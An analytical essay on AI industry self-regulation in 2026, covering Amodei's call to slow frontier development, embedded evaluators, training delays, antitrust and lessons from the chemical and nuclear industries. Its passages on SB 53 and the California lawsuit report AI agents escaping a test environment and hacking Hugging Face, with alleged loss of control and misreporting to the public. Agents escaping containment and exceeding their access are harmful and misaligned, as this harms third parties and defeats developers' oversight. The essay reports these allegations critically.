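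None of this rules out a fourth explanation, which is that slowing down together could be very profitable. Suppose every company spends $10 billion to train a model, brings in $2 billion a month from it, and has to replace it every six months because its rivals do. Each company brings in $24 billion a year and spends $20 billion on training, for a profit of $4 billion. If they all agree to replace their models every nine months, and customers keep paying the same, each spends only about $13 billion a year on training and its profit rises to almost $11 billion. They would need to agree because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers.

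Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a point in its favour, as he intended, but it also means that a leader who cared only about profit might support a joint slowdown as warmly as one who feared catastrophe. Their behaviour should differ only when slowing down would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

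### Amodei in 2013 and 2017

There is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, he discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger of superintelligence. Alexander links to the 62-page record. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He feared that an arms race would lead companies to neglect it, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, who suggested in an early presentation to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body.

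The September 2026 plan looks a lot like Hedley's. A man can't have adopted these views to raise the share price of a company he founded years later, so they are much better evidence than anything he has said since.

But they are evidence of what he believes about the danger, not of why he acts as he does now. Between 2017 and 2026, despite fearing an arms race, he founded one of the main companies in it. A sincere person might do this because he distrusted his rivals, but he might also do it because he wanted to win. We can't tell from an old podcast which motive was stronger.

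We can check whether Amodei's views on slowing down have changed in the direction that suited his company. In the September essay, he says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

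His explanation is reasonable but also convenient. A pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI, whereas by September 2026, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company has more to gain from a slowdown than one that is catching up. But the technology had changed, and senior people from Meta also supported the July statement, even though Meta would have to slow down while further behind. Anthropic's position may have made it easier for Amodei to change his mind, but it can't be the whole explanation.

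### Do their actions contradict their words?

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public offering on record. Altman had said that an OpenAI offering would be badly timed given the safety concerns.

Anthropic went public two months after its chief executive said the industry must slow down. Going public doesn't itself speed up AI, and a company with $81 billion in the bank can better afford to pause. But the listing also brought in many new shareholders, who might object to holding back models. If the chief executive expected to do that in the next year or two, it was an odd time to add them.

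Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a broader complaint about Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei thinks a successful company with good safety practices will push its competitors to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this but thinks that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its competitors race harder. He believes Anthropic's own standards are far too low, so raising competitors to them would not make up for the faster race.

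Amodei (2026) concedes half of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, where he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence, and it is hard to know how much of its speed it needs. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

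According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, and some of them accuse it of pushing the whole industry towards AI that improves itself. Days before the share offering, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to keep its one unilateral promise within about a month. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

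Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive details. METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has done this, and whether a conclusion depends heavily on the missing evidence. METR did both in its November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

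Critics doubted from the start that such evaluators could be independent. Karpf asks who would pay them. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who has the same skills but earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

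In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has also questioned the evaluators' independence.

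The complaint about authority is right, because METR can't stop a release and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The complaint about friendship is harder to assess, but METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the July models is some evidence against it. A captured evaluator would not have chosen to disagree on that subject, since Anthropic's duties under its own policy depended on the answer. As for pay, METR has historically been funded by donations and has taken no fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits.

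Karpf's question is more awkward for Accenture, Anthropic's other embedded evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to sell them Claude. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would be evaluating a product it also sells. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

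OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. With four organisations involved, a problem is less likely to stay hidden because one of them is friendly with OpenAI. But all four could still miss a problem in an area that OpenAI has not asked anyone to examine.

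Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have made similar arrangements. On September 29, all three joined the voluntary White House accord, which includes outside audits. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai attended in person, while Brockman represented OpenAI. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, which could make it more important.

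Google and Meta had also given outsiders some access before anyone talked about embedding them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company then approved which private information METR could disclose. xAI did not take part, so when Musk praised Amodei's plan, his own company was still the least open of the five to outside evaluators.

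### The six-week delay

By the end of November, the companies had let in observers but had not visibly slowed down. After the September essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no incident had caused the decision. If Anthropic was not satisfied by January, it would wait longer.

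Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that some launches slipped. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

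Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks at the old pace.

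The true cost is probably lower. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the company can use the idle chips to serve customers. Investors weren't worried. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise made each founder about $3.5 billion richer.

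The founders could not have known how the market would react to the delay, and the obvious guess was that the shares would fall, so it doesn't follow that they delayed the model to get richer. Other news may also have affected the shares, including rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption. But if investors keep rewarding delays, delays will stop being costly signals, and a leader who cared only about the share price would announce them too.

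Outsiders also can't rule out that the model was late for another reason, such as a shortage of chips, and that Anthropic presented the delay as caution. The staff moves count against this, because a company only pretending to be cautious would not usually take its most senior engineers off its main product. Hundreds of colleagues would also know whether those engineers had really moved.

In February, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its safety policy, partly because it thought stopping alone was pointless. In November it delayed training on its own anyway, though no rule required it. This is the best evidence so far that Amodei's call to slow down was sincere. It also fits his argument that a company should decide case by case when to slow down, but it means the public can't know in advance when Anthropic will do so.

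### A fortnight's wait

Anthropic also made a new promise about AI that improves itself. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

How much a waiting period slows research depends on its length. Suppose Anthropic trains a new frontier model every 91 days, and each one lets its researchers work 20% faster than the last. If they can use the new model immediately, they get through 91 × 1.2 = 109.2 days' worth of work, measured at the old speed. If they must use the old model for the first 14 days, they get through 14 + (77 × 1.2) = 106.4 days' worth, a loss of less than 3%. With a 75-day wait, the loss is about 14%.

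On these assumptions, the 14-day wait therefore barely slows Anthropic down. It may still be useful, because it gives Anthropic two weeks to notice that a model is misaligned before the model starts helping to build its successor. But it is weak evidence of how much speed Amodei would give up.

### Has anything slowed down?

No public measurement shows a slowdown so far. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was for October, the month after Amodei's first essay. But the models METR studied resulted from earlier decisions, so it would be unfair to expect the essay to have affected the estimate. The January models will be a better test.

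Competitors haven't announced similar delays either. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. If Google carries on at full speed, Anthropic will lose some of its lead and frontier AI will advance nearly as fast as before.

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it was not going further alone because pacing needs the whole industry. This fits the logic of the race, but it also lets Anthropic call for a slowdown indefinitely without having to make a large one. Amodei takes a stronger position in the November essay, writing that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

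### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown difficult. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements to produce less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to release models half as often, the Justice Department could prosecute them as a cartel, and their customers could sue for three times their losses. The example of companies that more than double their profits by slowing down together shows why courts distrust such agreements.

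Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was bad for public safety and said, in effect, that the engineers should take this argument to Congress. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same might be legally risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as illegal.

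Amodei has a good point when he writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But the law still leaves companies several options. Any of them can slow down alone. They can share safety research, and they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, which would solve the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying a rule instead of an agreement. A leader who blames antitrust law for the lack of a slowdown should be able to say which of these options he has tried.

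Amodei has at least pushed for a law. The November essay proposes one with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, strongly agrees on both points.

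Karpf complained in September that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. That objection is weaker now, because Amodei argued in November that the industry shouldn't be trusted to do so (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The timing also makes his proposal better evidence of whether he is sincere. A CEO risks little by asking for strict rules when Congress doesn't intend to pass them, but Democrats, whose leaders want AI legislation, take control of both houses in January, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

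### The steps against the five tests

The five tests ask whether a promise is costly, checkable, hard to reverse, enforceable by somebody else, and made before the cost fell due.

| Step | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to reverse? | Enforceable? | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Slightly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Somewhat, if they find problems | Yes, apart from redactions | No, but ending it would look bad | No | Yes |
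| OpenAI's four assessors | Somewhat, if they find problems | Partly, within agreed scopes | No, but ending it would look bad | Not by the public | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Moderately | Yes | No | No | No, it announced the pause afterwards |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Moderately | Only through evaluators | Yes, for the time already lost | No | Mostly no |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | Only through evaluators | No | No | Yes |

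Every step fails the fourth test, because no outsider can force a company to continue any of them. The two that required the most sacrifice are also the two that Anthropic announced after starting them, so they are better described as decisions than promises. They are evidence of what Amodei was willing to do in November, but they don't commit him to anything if a rival overtakes Anthropic in the spring.

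Embedding evaluators is a small step for Anthropic, but two of the other steps can't be checked without it. Nobody outside Anthropic can see when it starts to train a model or which model its researchers are using, but METR's embedded staff may be able to. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January, they could report whether it had finished the security and alignment work it gave as the reason for waiting, and whether anyone at the company thought it should have waited longer.

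## Can self-regulation work when motives are mixed?

AI companies have been writing and enforcing their own safety rules only since 2023, which is too short a time to judge how well this works. The American chemical and nuclear industries have done it for decades. Each began regulating itself after a disaster, and their results were very different.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members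 described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it never used its power to expel companies that ignored the rules.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

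Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that they found no benefit from membership. They could have missed a benefit if members reported their emissions more honestly, or improved in ways that emissions don't measure, such as preparing for accidents. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

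King and Lenox allow that either "conscious deception or naivete" could lead a company to adopt a code without changing its behaviour, so this result doesn't require anyone to have lied. Without inspections, outsiders can't tell such companies from others that adopted the same code and mean to follow it. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same drawback, since Anthropic and xAI get equal credit for signing it.

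The chemical industry eventually accepted part of the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks.

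### Why nuclear plants obey their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry police itself, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)). INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026)).

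Membership in INPO is voluntary, but utilities have strong reasons to join and follow its advice. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires the owners of every American reactor to help pay for a serious accident at any of them, currently up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety.

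The political damage from an accident spreads too. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed its own reactors. INPO also has the backing of the NRC, which can shut a plant. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Joseph Rees, call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty, to shut down. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning report on its management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

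Safety also saves these companies money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns.

INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. Still, people who know both bodies credit INPO with much of it.

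The arrangement is now under some strain. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because the industry's own safety culture is so strong. If fear of the regulator helped to create that culture, this is a risky reason to weaken the regulator. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. (Another, Oklo, which has Altman's support, said it hoped to join.)

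### How frontier AI compares

Embedded evaluators have begun to inspect frontier AI companies, but only when the companies invite them. Peer inspection would be much harder to arrange. Utilities in different regions rarely compete for customers, so one can lend its best engineers to inspect another. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would take some of the industry's most valuable secrets back to a competitor.

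Insurance puts very little pressure on AI companies. No American law makes them insure against a catastrophe or pay for each other's accidents, and California's legislators dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. If a law made five companies equally split the cost of a $10 billion accident at any one of them, each would owe $2 billion for a rival's carelessness and would have a strong reason to demand inspections. This could work for a large cyberattack, but not for human extinction, because no one would survive to collect the money.

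AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC, which licenses each reactor and can shut it down. The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was based on export controls, not on a safety standard that a company could have read and prepared for.

Shared damage is the most doubtful of these conditions. A disaster at one AI company could lead to strict laws for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals, which can't easily happen when a reactor melts down. The bad reputation that chemical companies shared after Bhopal led them to create a programme but wasn't enough to make it work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without fixing the problem.

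The small number of frontier companies is an advantage because each can watch the others, which Rees thought had helped INPO. But he also thought it mattered that regulation had softened competition between utilities, and AI companies compete intensely.

### What the new laws require

Laws can supply some of the missing pressure. The ones passed so far mostly turn promises the companies had already made into duties.

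| Rule | What is binding | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report the gravest incidents to the state, and don't mislead the public about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, because it has not taken effect |
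| The EU's AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulators gained the power to fine in August 2026, but no fine is known |
| The EU's code of practice | Nothing by itself, since companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act | None of its own | Not applicable |

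The European penalty is the only one in the table large enough to worry these companies. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so 3% would be about $12 billion, or 12,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials the power to check it. The report calls the law a first step that should generate evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. New York adopted a similar design. Its legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned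 releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

One of SB 53's two early tests came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing its deadline, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI read the framework differently and told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". California does not appear to have acted on the complaint. The dispute suggests that a company could weaken such a law without breaking it by writing a framework vague enough to support two readings.

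The second test came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills somebody or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, now says the narrower law was a mistake.

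California sued OpenAI over the attack anyway, on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, withheld information from investigators, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively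 with the attorney general.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) does not list SB 53 among the legal claims. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI Group would owe $200,000. A court could instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over profits and change how it tests models, which would matter more than the fines. But the case could take years unless a judge intervenes before the trial.

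So the first serious legal action over a loss of control rests on laws that aren't specific to AI. This is mildly encouraging, since a company can't escape these laws by rewriting its framework, but they work mainly after something has gone wrong.

### Who may speak up?

A regulator that never inspects a company on site depends on people inside it to report problems. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they tell the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that their company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order and legal fees.

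Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while working on something else may not qualify, and a contractor would not.

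Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. But many of the most worrying decisions in AI are legal, such as training a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. No public case has tested either the EU protection or SB 53's, and the California attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027.

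### "We will if the others do"

Company leaders often say that they would accept a burdensome safety measure if their rivals did too. They may be sincere, and the problem they describe is real. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry tends to suffer the consequences. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others do the work.

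A conditional promise can remove the temptation to race alone. The two careful leaders in the earlier example would rather hold back together than race together, but each thinks racing alone is safest. If each makes a binding promise to hold back for as long as the other does, neither can race alone for long, so both do better by holding back. This works only if each can quickly see what the other is doing.

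It also needs somebody to start. Two leaders who both say "I will slow down if you do" can keep their word forever without either slowing down. Treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once enough countries have joined. The Paris climate agreement took effect 30 days after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. AI companies could agree, with their governments' approval, that a limit would bind them all once a certain number had signed.

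When a company promises to accept a limit if other developers do, the number of developers it requires matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, each of the other nine is 90% likely to accept the limit, and they decide independently. If the company requires all nine to accept, there is a 39% chance it will have to keep its promise. If it requires only seven, the chance rises to 95%. Requiring unanimity lets the least careful developer block the limit, so a leader who wants to look willing without ever having to act has a reason to require it.

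Many safety measures don't have to depend on what rivals do. If only one company stops training for a year, a rival may overtake it, but a secure test environment protects Hugging Face whatever Google does. Pusateri's point that other labs have the same problem may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it would be a poor excuse for weak containment. OpenAI says it has strengthened its containment.

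A leader who sincerely wants his rivals to act should also try to get them to do so. In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is only weak evidence of a change of heart, because tougher rules looked likely by then and OpenAI had a reputation to repair. But a law that binds every company would be useful whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI and Anthropic also support a federal AI bill that Congress had not passed by mid-November (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

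### Better incentives or better leaders?

California's attorney general and OpenAI disagree about what caused the Hugging Face attack, and their dispute reflects a much older one about how much a company's leaders matter. The attorney general blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, which suggests that more careful leaders would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's claim that every major lab has run into the same problem suggests that changing the leaders would not help much.

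People who want to fix incentives think almost anyone in Altman's job would behave much as he does, because a chief executive who held back too often would lose researchers, investors and eventually the job. Their best example is Anthropic, whose founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders but came under the same pressure and dropped their own promise to pause. Putting Amodei in charge of OpenAI, as its directors discussed in 2023, might therefore have changed less than they expected.

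People who emphasise character can point to cases where leaders under similar pressure chose differently, as when Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Pentagon different answers in the same week. Research in other industries offers some support. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tracked senior managers who moved between large American companies and found that policies on investment, debt and acquisitions partly followed the manager, though the company explained much more than the manager did.

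A leader's character matters more when the rules leave more decisions open. Suppose a company faces 100 important safety decisions, and rules settle 30 of them correctly. The company would get 86 right under a careful leader who gets 80% of the rest right, and 58 under a careless leader who gets 40%. If the rules settled 80 decisions instead, the totals would be 96 and 88. Better rules help under either leader, and they shrink the gap between the two from 28 decisions to 8.

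Current rules leave most decisions to the companies, so it matters who runs them. But the public can't choose better leaders. Boards appoint chief executives, two of the seven leaders can replace any director who opposes them, and outsiders are poor judges of character. Voters and legislators can change the leaders' incentives, so even someone who thinks character matters more has good reason to start with incentives.

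Leaders also help decide which rules they will face. Amodei and Brockman are trying to move those rules in opposite directions, Amodei through proposals to Congress and Brockman through political donations. If either succeeds, the effects could outlast his time in charge.
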